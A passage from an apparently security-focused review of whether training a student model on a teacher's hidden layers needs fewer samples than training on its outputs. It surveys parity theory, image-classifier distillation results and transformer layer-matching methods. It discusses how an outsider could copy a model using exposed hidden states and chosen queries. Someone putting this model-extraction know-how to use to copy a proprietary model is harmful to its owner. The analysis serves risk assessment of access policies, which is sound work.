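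Gupta and Karmalkar (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction*, found a similar clue in the finished teacher's hidden layer. They train the student's first layer to match a random projection of the teacher's first layer, then train the whole student on the teacher's outputs. This works because the teacher's first layer puts larger weights on the relevant values, so a random mixture of its units typically correlates about d times as strongly with those values as with the others. The first phase identifies the relevant values, which leaves only about 2^k possible functions.

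A student trained on the richer signal can provably reach loss ε with about 2^O(k) · poly(d, k) · ε⁻² · log(k/ε) samples. A student that sees only the teacher's outputs needs at least about d^min(2c, k−1) samples, where the teacher's own loss is about d^−c. The exponent depends on c because an imperfect teacher's outputs contain clues the student can use. For d = 100 and k = 4, the lower bound reaches its maximum of one million samples only if the teacher's loss is about 0.001 or less. At a loss of 0.01, the bound is 10,000.

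Gupta and Karmalkar don't state the polynomial in their total sample count, but they say the first phase needs about (kd)² · log(md) samples for a teacher with m hidden units. The table sets m to 50,000, as in their experiments.

| d = 100, constants ignored | k = 4 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sets of relevant values | 3.9 million | 1.2 billion |
| Outputs only, lower bound | 1 million | 10 billion |
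| Hidden layer, upper bound for the first phase | 2.5 million | 5.6 million |

At k = 4 the theory therefore proves no saving. The advantage appears at k = 6, where the gap is more than a thousandfold before counting the second phase. The theorem also requires d to be at least about k⁴, which is 256 for k = 4 and 1,296 for k = 6, so it may not cover d = 100.

The experiment at d = 100 and k = 6 is more direct evidence. A student with 100 hidden units trained on the teacher's hidden layer for 500,000 samples, then switched to its outputs. It had learned the puzzle by one million samples, while a student trained only on outputs had made no real progress after two million. The first student therefore needed at most half as many samples. The true difference could be far larger, but measuring it would have required training the second student until it succeeded.

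### Why language models may gain less

Hidden states do better on the parity puzzle, but the result weakens the argument that they help because they carry more bits. Each answer to a parity question contains one bit, and picking one set out of 3.9 million takes about 22 bits. A few more than 22 random examples are therefore enough in principle for a computer to find the right set by trying them all. Students trained on answers alone need a million samples because gradient descent searches badly when a partly correct set predicts no better than chance. The hidden layer helps by guiding that search.

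A copier who can choose the queries doesn't need the hidden layer either. They can record the teacher's answer to any input, then flip one value at a time. The answer changes only when the flipped value is relevant, so 101 queries are enough to find the relevant values. Boix-Adserà gives a version for any function of a few inputs, in which the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of d. The lower bounds for learning from outputs assume random examples, but real copiers write their own prompts.

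A student can also learn language gradually. One that understands only the last few words can already predict the next one better than chance, and it improves as it learns to use more of the text. Reasoning models write out many of their steps as text, which has no counterpart in the parity experiments. And copiers usually start from a strong open model that has already learned most of the useful intermediate features, whereas the parity students started from scratch. These differences should make G smaller for language models than for parities, though perhaps not for skills where a student makes no progress until it has learned several parts of the skill.

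Gupta and Karmalkar also tried their method on BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words. On Wikipedia text, a student a third as wide as its teacher became significantly more accurate when it trained on four intermediate layers in turn before the outputs. But they set the temperature for the outputs to 10⁻²⁰, which leaves almost nothing except the teacher's top choice. Their comparison is therefore closer to comparing hidden states with text than with full probabilities. This makes it useful for judging what outsiders would gain, but it provides little evidence about the gain over logit distillation.

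In a test on sentences from an artificial grammar, every student trained for 6,000 steps. Matching the teacher's hidden states at three layers in turn worked better than training on outputs alone, but matching a single layer seems to have done worse than using no hidden states. Gupta and Karmalkar suggest that the student's lower layers may have overfitted to the teacher's upper ones.

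## Hints and attention transfer when training data is scarce

Researchers first matched hidden layers in image classifiers, and a few of them also measured how the student did with very few training images. Their experiments give a rough idea of G, the gain in sample efficiency, on real data instead of puzzles.

Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks. Each layer covers the image with a grid and outputs a vector for every position. The numbers in a vector are its channels. A layer with a 16 × 16 grid gives a copier 256 vectors per image, each roughly the counterpart of a language model's hidden state for one token.

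### Hints

Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) introduced hidden-layer distillation in *FitNets* to train students that were deeper than the teacher but much thinner, which was hard to do at the time. They used one of the teacher's hidden layers as a "hint" for one of the student's layers to learn from. They chose the middle layer of each network because a hint close to the student's output leaves the student less freedom.

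A projector r maps the student's activations to the teacher's width. The student's layers up to the chosen one then train together with the projector to minimise

L = ½ ‖u(x) − r(v(x))‖²

where u(x) is the teacher's activations for image x and v(x) is the student's. After this phase the whole student trains on the labels and the teacher's softened outputs, at a temperature of 3.

A projector that connected every number in the student's layer to every number in the teacher's would need 25 million weights for an 8 × 8 grid with 32 channels in the student and 192 in the teacher. That is ten times as many weights as Romero and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 student has. They instead used a convolutional projector, which applies the same small map at each position. If that map takes input from one position at a time, it needs only 6,144 weights.

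The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. All the students started from random weights.

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 5 | 9 million | 90.18% |
| FitNet 1 | 11 | 250,000 | 89.01% |
| FitNet 2 | 11 | 862,000 | 91.06% |
| FitNet 3 | 13 | 1.6 million | 91.10% |
| FitNet 4 | 19 | 2.5 million | 91.61% |

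Three of the students beat a teacher several times their size, partly because they were deeper. On MNIST handwritten digits, a thin student's error was 1.9% when it trained on labels, 0.65% with logit distillation, and 0.51% when hints came before distillation, so most of the improvement came from the teacher's outputs rather than the hints.

Hints made a bigger difference to whether a deep student could learn at all. With a budget of 30 million multiplications per image, Romero and colleagues couldn't train networks of more than five layers on labels or more than seven with logit distillation, but with hints they trained one of 13 layers. They concluded that hints give the student a better starting point. Later designs such as residual networks have removed some of this advantage by making very deep networks much easier to train.

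### Attention transfer

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, asked whether the student needs the teacher's full activations. They match only where the teacher's activity is concentrated. These networks don't have the attention step of a transformer, and "attention" here means a map of how strongly a layer responds at each position. The usual map adds up the squares of all the channels:

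Q = Σᵢ Aᵢ²

where Aᵢ is the grid of values for channel i. Dividing Q by its length ‖Q‖ makes maps from different networks comparable. The loss for each pair of layers is then

(β/2) ‖ Q_S/‖Q_S‖ − Q_T/‖Q_T‖ ‖

where S is the student, T is the teacher and β sets the weight of this term. It is added to the ordinary loss on the labels.

Suppose a teacher's layer has a 2 × 2 grid and two channels, and the student's has one channel.

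| Position | Teacher's channels | Teacher's Q | Normalised | Student's channel | Student's Q | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2, 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 1, −1 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The teacher's map has length √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5 and the student's has length 2. The distance between the normalised maps is √0.20, or about 0.45. Training will mainly strengthen the student's response at the top left and weaken it at the bottom right. The method needs no projector, because each map has one number per position however many channels its layer has.

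Attention maps discard the signs of activations and the differences between channels, but matching them worked better than matching the full activations. On CIFAR-10, a student with 0.2 million parameters had an error of 8.77% when trained alone. This fell to 8.51% when it matched a larger teacher's full activations, 7.93% when it matched the attention maps and 7.41% with logit distillation. Attention transfer beat full activations in all four teacher–student pairs, but it beat logit distillation in only two. Matching either full activations or attention maps greatly sped up training, so a method can save a lot of compute and still add little to final accuracy.

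On ImageNet, a much larger set of images, attention transfer cut a student's error from 30.4% to 29.3%. Logit distillation slowed training there, possibly because Zagoruyko and Komodakis had kept its settings from CIFAR. They also matched gradients with respect to the input image, which worked less well than matching activations.

### Information and contrast

The hint loss treats every channel of the teacher as equally important, even one that the student has no hope of predicting. Ahn, Damianou and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Information Distillation for Knowledge Transfer*, start from the mutual information between the teacher's activations t and the student's activations s:

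I(t; s) = H(t) − H(t|s)

This is the amount by which knowing s reduces the uncertainty about t. Nobody can compute it exactly for real networks, so they maximise a lower bound. A projector μ predicts t from s, and the student and projector train together to minimise

Σₙ [ ln σₙ + (tₙ − μₙ(s))² / (2σₙ²) ]

where σₙ is a learned estimate of how far off the prediction for channel n usually is. If every σₙ is fixed at 1, this becomes the hint loss.

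Suppose the student can predict one channel with a mean squared error of 0.01 and another with an error of 4. The best σₙ² for each channel equals its mean squared error, so the loss weights squared errors in the first channel 400 times as heavily as those in the second. This keeps the student from using much of its limited capacity on the second channel. Ahn and colleagues also use a projector with several layers, while FitNets used a single layer.

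Tian, Krishnan and Isola (2019), in *Contrastive Representation Distillation*, object that logit distillation compares the outputs one at a time and ignores how they vary together. Their method compares inputs with each other. The student's vector for an image should be close to the teacher's vector for the same image and far from its vectors for other images. A common loss of this type is

−ln [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) ]

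where s(i,j) is the similarity between the student's vector for image i and the teacher's for image j, and τ is a temperature. The student doesn't have to reproduce any of the teacher's numbers exactly, as long as it arranges the images in the same way.

Tian and colleagues report that their method beats logit distillation and other leading methods at model compression and several related tasks. The method needs a large memory buffer to hold both networks' vectors for every training sample, according to *Contrastive Representation Distillation via Multi-Scale Feature Decoupling* (2025). A copier who had already collected the teacher's vectors could fill the teacher's half of the buffer without further queries.

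### Shrinking CIFAR-10

Ahn and colleagues ran the most useful experiment for judging sample efficiency. They used a teacher trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to train a much smaller student on all or a fraction of those images, with each of the methods above except the contrastive one. The student differs from the teacher in width and depth, and the paper describes no copying of weights into it. The last column is an estimate of how many images logit distillation would need to match information distillation, interpolated on a logarithmic scale from the paper's figures.

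| Training images | Labels only | Logit distillation | Hints | Attention transfer | Information distillation | Images logit distillation would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 90.7% | 91.3% | 90.6% | 91.6% | 91.9% | More than 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 84.7% | 86.1% | 84.8% | 87.3% | 89.7% | About 31,000 |
| 5,000 | 79.6% | 82.2% | 80.7% | 84.9% | 88.1% | About 18,500 |
| 1,000 | 58.8% | 64.2% | 68.9% | 73.4% | 81.6% | About 4,700 |

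With the full training set, information distillation is 0.6 points ahead of logit distillation. The gap grows to 3.6 points at 10,000 images, 5.9 at 5,000 and 17.4 at 1,000. Plain hints are worse than logit distillation until there are only 1,000 images. So the benefit of training on hidden layers depends heavily on both the amount of data and the loss.

A lead of 17 points corresponds to a G of less than five, because accuracy rises steeply with more images when there are so few. At 5,000 and 10,000 images, G is between three and four. Compared with training on labels alone, which is closer to copying from text, G is about 6.5 at 1,000 images and 3.8 at 10,000. These savings matter, but they are far below the hundredfold saving that would make the research grant in the earlier example dangerous.

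Adding logit distillation to information distillation made the student slightly worse with the full dataset and three points worse with 1,000 images. Someone copying a model with access to its hidden layers might therefore do better by ignoring its outputs for part of the training.

The comparison also depends on how good the logit distillation was. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) compared logit distillation with training on labels at many data sizes and found that distillation reached the same performance with roughly a third of the data. The benefit was largest when data was scarce. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, a student trained on a tenth of the images scored 35.4% from labels and 60.8% from the teacher's outputs.

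With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, their distilled student did as well as a label-trained one would with about 13,000. Ahn and colleagues' logit-distilled student only matched one trained on about 7,000 labelled images. The networks differ, but a stronger baseline could perhaps halve G at that size. With 1,000 images, the two papers' baselines gain about equally, so the large gap there is harder to attribute to a weak baseline.

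Matching hidden layers can also beat logit distillation when training data isn't scarce. Ahn and colleagues distilled a convolutional network into a multilayer perceptron, which doesn't use the grid structure of an image, on the full CIFAR-10 training set. The largest perceptron reached about 70% accuracy with logit distillation, no better than with labels alone, compared with 76.0% with hints and 85.2% with information distillation. Hidden layers may matter more when the student is a very different kind of network from the teacher and the outputs alone don't guide it to a good solution.

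### Teachers from another task

Ahn and colleagues also tested transfer between different tasks, using a teacher trained on ImageNet and a student that had to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene. Since the teacher had no outputs for these scenes, the logit method trained the student to predict the teacher's scores for ImageNet categories. The table also includes a student of the same design that had already been trained on ImageNet and learned the scenes without the teacher.

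| Images per class | Logit matching | Hints | Information distillation | Pretrained student, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 80 | 63.4% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.0% |
| 50 | 51.8% | 60.5% | 63.7% | 66.0% |
| 25 | 41.0% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 58.1% |
| 10 | 22.8% | 36.9% | 51.0% | 47.9% |

Here even plain hints beat logit matching at every size. Information distillation with ten images per class did about as well as logit matching with 50, so G is again about five. The teacher's middle layers probably contain general visual features useful for scenes, while its outputs are tied to the ImageNet categories.

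The last column matters more for the security question. The pretrained student did roughly as well without a teacher as the untrained student did with the teacher's hidden layers. A copier who starts from a strong open model would therefore benefit from the teacher's hidden states only if they provided something that model lacks. These experiments don't test that, because Ahn and colleagues don't report a pretrained student that also learned from the teacher's hidden layers.

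### Very few images, and inherited weights

Some of the best results with tiny data sets come from students that started with part of the teacher's network. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Few Sample Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Network Compression*, removed 77% of the parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which cut its accuracy from 92.7% to 47.9%. With 100 unlabelled images, they restored it to 90.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on all 50,000 labelled images reached 91.5%.

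Their method adds a small linear map Q at the end of each block of layers in the student. It chooses Q by least squares, so that the student's activations come as close as possible to the teacher's:

Q* = argmin Σᵢ ‖Q Xᵢˢ − Xᵢᵗ‖

where Xᵢˢ and Xᵢᵗ are the student's and teacher's activations for image i. Two linear maps in a row make a single linear map, so Q can be merged into the layer before it and the finished student is no larger. This needs very little data because there is so little to learn. For a block with 64 channels, Q has 4,096 numbers. If the grid is 16 × 16, then 100 images supply 25,600 vectors to fit them.

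Images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, worked just as well. But an outsider couldn't build this student, because it had kept the most important parts of the teacher and needed only a correction.

On MNIST, Li and colleagues also tested students that started from random weights. These students are closer to what an outsider could build, although they still had the teacher's structure, with half as many channels.

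| Training images | Labels only | Hints | Least-squares matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.9% | 86.1% | 94.4% |
| 50 | 66.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| 200 | 86.7% | 96.5% | 97.8% |

Training on ten images with the teacher's activations worked better than training on 200 with labels, so G is above 20 compared with labels. This is the largest saving in these image experiments, but the task was very easy. Li and colleagues chose which of the teacher's channels to match by looking at its weights, though someone without the weights could perhaps choose by how active the channels are. They don't report logit distillation on the same images, so the advantage of activations over outputs is unknown.

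Other few-sample methods need more than read access. *Few Shot Network Compression via Cross Distillation* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2019) interweaves the hidden layers of the teacher and student to reduce two problems: a compressed network easily overfits a few images, and its errors build up from layer to layer. *Progressive Network Grafting for Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) grafts trained blocks of the student onto the teacher until they replace all of it. With a few unlabelled images per class, the resulting students matched ones distilled on the full CIFAR sets. Someone who can only read activations can't put their own layers inside the teacher, so a company that offers read access alone would rule out grafting.

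The table sums up which students an outsider could have built.

| Experiment | Student's starting weights | Fewest images | Logit distillation on the same images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Random | Full set | Yes |
| Ahn and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | None copied from the teacher | 1,000 | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Inherited from the teacher | 100 | No |
| Li and colleagues, MNIST | Random | 10 | No |

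### Recent tests and what carries over to language models

Recent image studies have produced conflicting results on whether training a student to match the teacher's hidden layers helps at all. In *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs* (2026), logit distillation improved every student in the main experiments, and hints did worse than logit distillation in all 15 paired runs. Attention transfer hurt one family of students on average and helped another. Matching the teacher's activations didn't necessarily improve a student's accuracy.

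The same study warns that small choices in how the loss is computed can change its strength by orders of magnitude. For example, a layer with a 16 × 16 grid and 64 channels has 16,384 numbers, so summing the squared errors gives a loss 16,384 times as large as averaging them. Hints may therefore do poorly only because researchers gave them the wrong weight, or do well because they were tuned more carefully than the baseline.

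*Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (Cooper, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Cooper, Chen and colleagues train all of the student except its final classifier on hidden-layer losses alone, and use a measure of quality to choose which of the teacher's layers to match. They report accuracy gains of up to 15% over standard approaches on three image data sets. This fits Ahn and colleagues' finding that also matching the teacher's outputs made information distillation worse. Matching hidden layers may work better than the controlled study suggests, but this depends on choosing the layers and losses well.

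These results are only historical background for frontier language models. The classifiers in the CIFAR-10 tables have between 0.2 million and 9 million parameters and choose among ten classes. Most of their students were trained from scratch, and with 1,000 images they had little to learn from besides the teacher. Hidden layers helped these classifiers most when data was scarce, and someone copying a language model would face similar scarcity mainly if the owner capped the number of teacher tokens.

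A language model can get many training examples from a few problems. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 1,024 mathematics problems, about a seventeenth of the full set. With each of three distillation methods, the student matched the performance of one trained on the full set, because it could attempt each problem repeatedly and produce different solutions. But the teacher has to process those new attempts, so using fewer problems doesn't necessarily save teacher tokens.

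Image experiments can also require more teacher queries than the number of training images suggests. Zagoruyko and Komodakis randomly flipped and cropped their CIFAR images during training, and each new version gives different activations. An outsider who did this would have to query the teacher again for each version, so 1,000 images could require many thousands of queries.

Guigon and colleagues adapted the hint method's two phases to train small language models on ordinary web text. Their students did not consistently beat models trained with logit distillation on downstream tests.

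## Matching the layers of one transformer to another

Before one transformer can learn from another's hidden states, researchers have to decide which numbers in the student should correspond to which numbers in the teacher. Guigon and colleagues used a teacher with 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers, and a student with 18 layers and vectors of 640. The teacher's numbers were also larger, with a mean square of about 300,000 in its middle layer, compared with about 100,000 in a trained model of the student's size. A training method has to account for these differences in layer count, vector length and scale.

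### Width, depth and scale

When the student's and teacher's hidden states have different widths, the usual solution is a projector that maps one width to the other. A linear projector from a student's 640 numbers to a teacher's 2,560 has 1.6 million weights and is not needed after training. The loss can fall because the projector has improved while the student has barely changed, which may be why frozen projectors sometimes work better. *Knowledge Distillation of Russian Language Models with Reduction of Vocabulary* (2022) reports that frozen projectors beat trainable ones by 1 to 26 points on a question-answering test.

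Another option is to shrink the teacher's vectors to the student's size. *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?* (2026) uses a frozen projection to reduce them from 4,096 numbers per token to 1,024. It then sorts both models' values and matches them in order, so the student has to reproduce the distribution of the teacher's values. This worked best overall among eight distillation variants.

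Centered kernel alignment (CKA) needs no projector, because it compares how the tokens relate to each other within each model. Take the hidden states of many tokens, subtract the average, and stack them as the rows of a matrix H_T for the teacher and H_S for the student. Then

CKA = ‖H_Tᵀ H_S‖² / ( ‖H_Tᵀ H_T‖ · ‖H_Sᵀ H_S‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 0 if the two sets of states are uncorrelated and 1 if they have the same arrangement.

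Suppose the teacher has two numbers per token, and its centred states for four tokens are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The student has one number per token. If its states are 1, 1, −1 and −1, it follows the teacher's first number and CKA is 64/(16.5 × 4), or 0.97. If its states are 1, −1, 1 and −1, it follows the teacher's second number and CKA is 0.24. A narrow student therefore gets the highest CKA by capturing the directions in which the teacher's states vary most.

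Multiplying all the values in the student's representations by ten, or rotating their coordinates, doesn't change the CKA score. CKA therefore compares how a model organises its representations, as *OWLET* (2026) points out, and ignores their arbitrary basis and scale.

Differences in depth require a rule for pairing layers. The most common rule pairs layers at the same relative depth:

l′ = round(l × L_T / L_S)

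where l is the student's layer, l′ is the teacher's, and L_S and L_T are the numbers of layers. With 12 layers in the student and 48 in the teacher, the student's layer 2 learns from layer 8 and its layer 4 from layer 16. *ALP-KD* (2020) objects that this ignores most of a deep teacher's layers, and that nobody knows before training which ones matter. Its method uses all of them by matching each student layer to a weighted combination.

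Most researchers divide each vector by its length before comparing, to remove differences in scale. If the teacher's state is (30, 40) and the student's is (6, 8), the squared error is 1,600, although the vectors point in the same direction. After normalisation the error is zero. Guigon and colleagues considered this step essential for their models, because the teacher's activations grow from layer to layer and a student with fewer layers can't naturally reach the same size.

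### What the main methods match

Researchers developed most of these methods on BERT, whose base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Knowledge Distillation for BERT Model Compression*, match the hidden state of just one token per text. This is an extra token at the start, whose last hidden state BERT uses for classification. Matching every token would cost more and might add noise. The loss for each pair of layers is

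‖ h_S/‖h_S‖ − h_T/‖h_T‖ ‖²

which equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The loss has no projector, so it fails when the widths differ. Sun and colleagues tried two pairing rules for a six-layer student. Its first five layers learned either from the teacher's layers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 or from layers 7 to 11. They left out the last layer because ordinary distillation already covers it.

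In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) moved distillation to pretraining so that one student could later learn many tasks. They combined the ordinary language-modelling loss with logit distillation and a cosine distance between the student's and teacher's hidden states. The student was 40% smaller than BERT and kept 97% of its language understanding. Like Sun and colleagues' students, it had the teacher's width and was initialized with some of the teacher's layers.

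*TinyBERT* (Jiao, Yin and colleagues, 2019) uses a linear projector so that the student can be narrower than its teacher. The student is trained to match the teacher's hidden states, attention matrices and embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. The attention matrices don't need a projector because they have one entry for every pair of positions, so their size doesn't depend on the model's width. This matching is applied during pretraining and again on each task. The four-layer student reached more than 96.8% of BERT's performance on GLUE, a set of English classification tasks, at less than a seventh of BERT's size.

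MiniLM, from 2020, drops hidden states and matches only the last layer's attention step. The student copies the attention weights and the value relations. A value is the vector a token contributes when other positions attend to it, and the value relations measure how similar each token's value is to every other token's. They are computed as softmax(VVᵀ/√d), where the rows of V are the values and d is their width. They need no projector, for the same reason as attention matrices.

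Liang and colleagues (2023) argue that a hidden state contains much that a task doesn't need. They first train small filters on the layers of both models to pick out the task-relevant part, then match the filtered states. According to Guigon and colleagues, this was the only earlier work to try hidden-layer distillation on decoder-only models, the type that current chatbots use. It covered only continued pretraining, with a 12-layer GPT-2 as the teacher and a six-layer student that started with copies of some of the teacher's layers.

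Dasgupta and Cohn (2025), in *Improving Language Model Distillation Through Hidden State Matching*, use 1 − √CKA as the loss between paired layers. A single batch contains too few tokens to estimate CKA reliably, so they sum the matrices from several batches before computing it. Their students are narrower than their teachers and can't start from the teachers' weights, which makes them more relevant to theft than most BERT-era students.

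### How much the internal loss adds

A good way to test these methods is to train the same student with and without the internal loss. Sun and colleagues found that, compared with logit distillation alone, adding their loss raised a six-layer student's accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points on most GLUE tasks and lowered it by about a point on one of the smallest. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, the student scored 54.3% when trained on labels, 58.7% with logit distillation, and 60.3% with both logit distillation and the hidden-state loss, so the teacher's outputs helped more than its internals did.

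They also concluded that their method works better with plenty of training data, and attributed the drop in performance on the small task to overfitting. This conflicts with the image experiments, where hidden layers helped most when data was scarce. Their evidence is weak, though, because performance improved by 0.8 points on the smallest task, which had 2,500 examples.

Dasgupta and Cohn's results cover larger models and bigger differences in size. Their scores measure overlap with reference summaries or translations.

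| Student | Task | Times smaller than teacher | No hidden-state loss | Linear projector | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 80M parameters | Summarising news | 5.5 | 27.4 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| BART, 239M | Summarising news | 1.8 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.8 |
| mBART, 122M | English to Romanian | 5.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 18.7 |
| mBART, 300M | English to Romanian | 2.0 | 23.6 | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| Flan-T5, 145M | English to Spanish | 19.7 | 25.3 | Did not converge | 27.2 |
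| Flan-T5, 780M | English to Spanish | 3.6 | 30.6 | Did not converge | 31.8 |

CKA improved every student here, while the projector helped only the larger ones. Dasgupta and Cohn conclude that a linear map can't match hidden states that are too different. But as with hints for image classifiers, the projector may have done badly only because of its loss weight. Dasgupta and Cohn weighted every term equally, even though a squared error has no upper limit and the CKA loss does.

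The jump from 8.8 to 18.7 is also less impressive than it looks, because a baseline that scores 8.8 has barely learned to translate. The same student went from 34.5 to 39.2 on English to French.

Dasgupta and Cohn tested a case closer to an outsider's. They trained a 67-million-parameter BERT student from random weights on up to 9.6 million web texts, using the teacher's probabilities and CKA. The student matched or beat DistilBERT, which had started from the teacher's layers, on all eight GLUE tasks. A copier with enough text can therefore make up for not having the weights, at least at this scale. But the student had 12 narrow layers instead of DistilBERT's six wide ones, and it still beat DistilBERT on most tasks when a linear projector replaced CKA, so its shape or the long training may account for much of the result.

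These experiments show that hidden states can improve a student on the same text, usually by one or two points. They don't give G, because none of them changes the amount of teacher output while holding the target score fixed.

### Whether it matters which layers match

If the student benefits from copying the steps of the teacher's computation, it should matter a great deal that its early layers learn from the teacher's early layers. *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (Yu, Wen and Mou, 2025) tested this by deliberately pairing student and teacher layers in implausible ways. For classification, the teacher had 12 layers and the students had three. For the two text-generation tasks, the teachers had 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, and the students had three of each. All the students trained on the teacher's outputs, and most also matched its hidden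 states.

The table shows accuracy on MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and BLEU scores for English–Romanian translation. "Random" students started from random weights, and "inherited" students started from copies of the teacher's layers.

| Layer pairing | MNLI, random | MNLI, inherited | Translation, random | Translation, inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 63.2 | 77.4 | 8.02 | 22.36 |
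| In order | 72.5 | 79.7 | 18.13 | 22.65 |
| Reversed | 69.3 | 79.2 | 17.15 | 21.57 |
| All to the middle layer | 74.0 | 79.4 | 17.16 | 21.89 |
| Shuffled | 71.2 | 79.3 | 16.70 | 22.04 |

A student whose lowest layer learned from one of the teacher's highest layers still gained six points on MNLI. For the random students, the choice of pairing changed scores by up to 4.7 points, but every pairing beat no matching by more than that. In the published version, Yu and colleagues conclude that layer selection needn't be the main concern and that pairing layers in order works well in most cases.

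Matching didn't always help. On DART, a task that turns data into text, all four pairings lowered the scores of students that started with random weights by about five or six BLEU points, perhaps because the students overfitted. For students that started with inherited weights, three of the four pairings made translation slightly worse.

Inheriting the teacher's weights also helped more than matching its hidden states. On MNLI, inherited weights alone added 14 points to the random student's score, compared with 6 to 11 for matching. A copier would instead start from a strong open model, which has had far more training than a random student but has none of the teacher's weights.

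Yu and colleagues explain their result by the angle between two teacher layers, as seen from the student's hidden state. If the student is at (0, 0) and the teacher layers are at (10, 2) and (8, −3), training towards either layer moves the student mostly to the right. They found that the angle was usually less than 90 degrees. This makes sense in a transformer because each layer adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers share most of their content.

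The explanation also suggests that the choice of layer could matter more for a large, capable student than for a three-layer one, because the directions to different layers spread apart as the student gets closer to the teacher. Yu and colleagues' evidence comes from small models, so the result may not hold for a copy of a frontier model.

### Turning layers into word predictions

Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, object to matching hidden states with squared error because an error of a given size can change the model's predictions a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. They use the logit lens, an interpretability technique that applies the model's final output matrix W to an earlier layer:

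p = softmax(Wh)

The result is a rough guess at the next token from partway through the computation. The student and teacher each use their own W to assign probabilities to the same vocabulary, so their hidden states can have different widths. Training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is their average KL divergence from their midpoint. It penalises the student for probabilities that are too high as well as too low.

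The teacher was a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the smallest student had 120 million. Averaged over five sets of instructions, this student's ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with reference answers, was 17.56 with logit distillation, 20.38 with squared error on hidden states and 21.12 with DistillLens. For a student with 340 million parameters, the scores were 21.02, 21.26 and 23.72, so squared error scored only 0.24 points higher than logit distillation.

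The number of matched layers made little difference. Matching one middle layer raised the smallest student's score by 3.06, and matching five raised it by 3.56. Matching two, three or four layers did slightly worse than matching one. Five layers spread through the model did better than the first five or the last five, but all three clearly beat logit distillation.

The improvement was much smaller when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, which it did on three of the five sets. On those sets, DistillLens closed about half of the gap between the logit-distilled student and the teacher in word overlap with the reference answers, but only about 9% of the gap in grades. The student seems to have learned to phrase its answers more like the references without becoming much better at answering.

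This result, together with Yu and colleagues' result from reversing layers, weakens the claim that students learn the steps of a computation from hidden states. Much of the gain apparently comes from content that most of the teacher's layers share. If so, a company wouldn't necessarily remove most of the risk by releasing one layer instead of sixty. The signal may also not be very specific to the teacher, in which case hidden states from an open model would have helped the student nearly as much. Matching the same student to an unrelated model would test this directly.

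However, the internal signal contains something that outputs don't teach. Dhakal and colleagues found that a student trained only on the teacher's outputs came to resemble it in the final layer but remained quite different in the earlier ones. In *OWLET*'s test, the student and teacher started as identical copies, but the teacher received extra input. Training on the teacher's outputs brought their predictions closer together, but their hidden states remained organised differently. These experiments don't show whether a student loses any ability by reaching similar answers through different hidden states.

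### When the tokenizers differ

Dhakal and colleagues used only students and teachers from the same family, and say that different vocabularies currently prevent them from pairing models across families. A copier would usually face this problem, because their student would probably be an open model from another company, whose tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) has a different vocabulary.

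Suppose the teacher splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and the student splits it into "unbeliev" and "able". The teacher's probability for "un" has no counterpart in the student, but the two models can still be compared after "unbeliev", where both have read the same text. If the teacher gave "un" a probability of 0.2 and then "believ" a probability of 0.9, the student's target for "unbeliev" would be their product, 0.18. This is approximate, because the teacher may also have other ways of splitting the same letters, and its training doesn't guarantee that their probabilities agree.

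*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) trains the student on one probability per shared chunk of text, instead of one for every token in the vocabulary at every position. This discards most of the signal in the teacher's probabilities. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 500 shared chunks, it leaves 500 numbers instead of 100 million. To make up for the loss, the method can add a hidden-state term, which uses a projector to match the two models' full hidden-state vectors, but only at aligned positions.

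A tokenizer different from the teacher's damages logit distillation more than hidden-state matching, so hidden states may be more useful to an outsider than experiments within one model family suggest. The Russian experiments offer some support for this. Their students had a smaller vocabulary than the teacher, and in one group the best students trained on the teacher's hidden states without its output probabilities.

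## Hidden-layer losses against logit distillation in large language models

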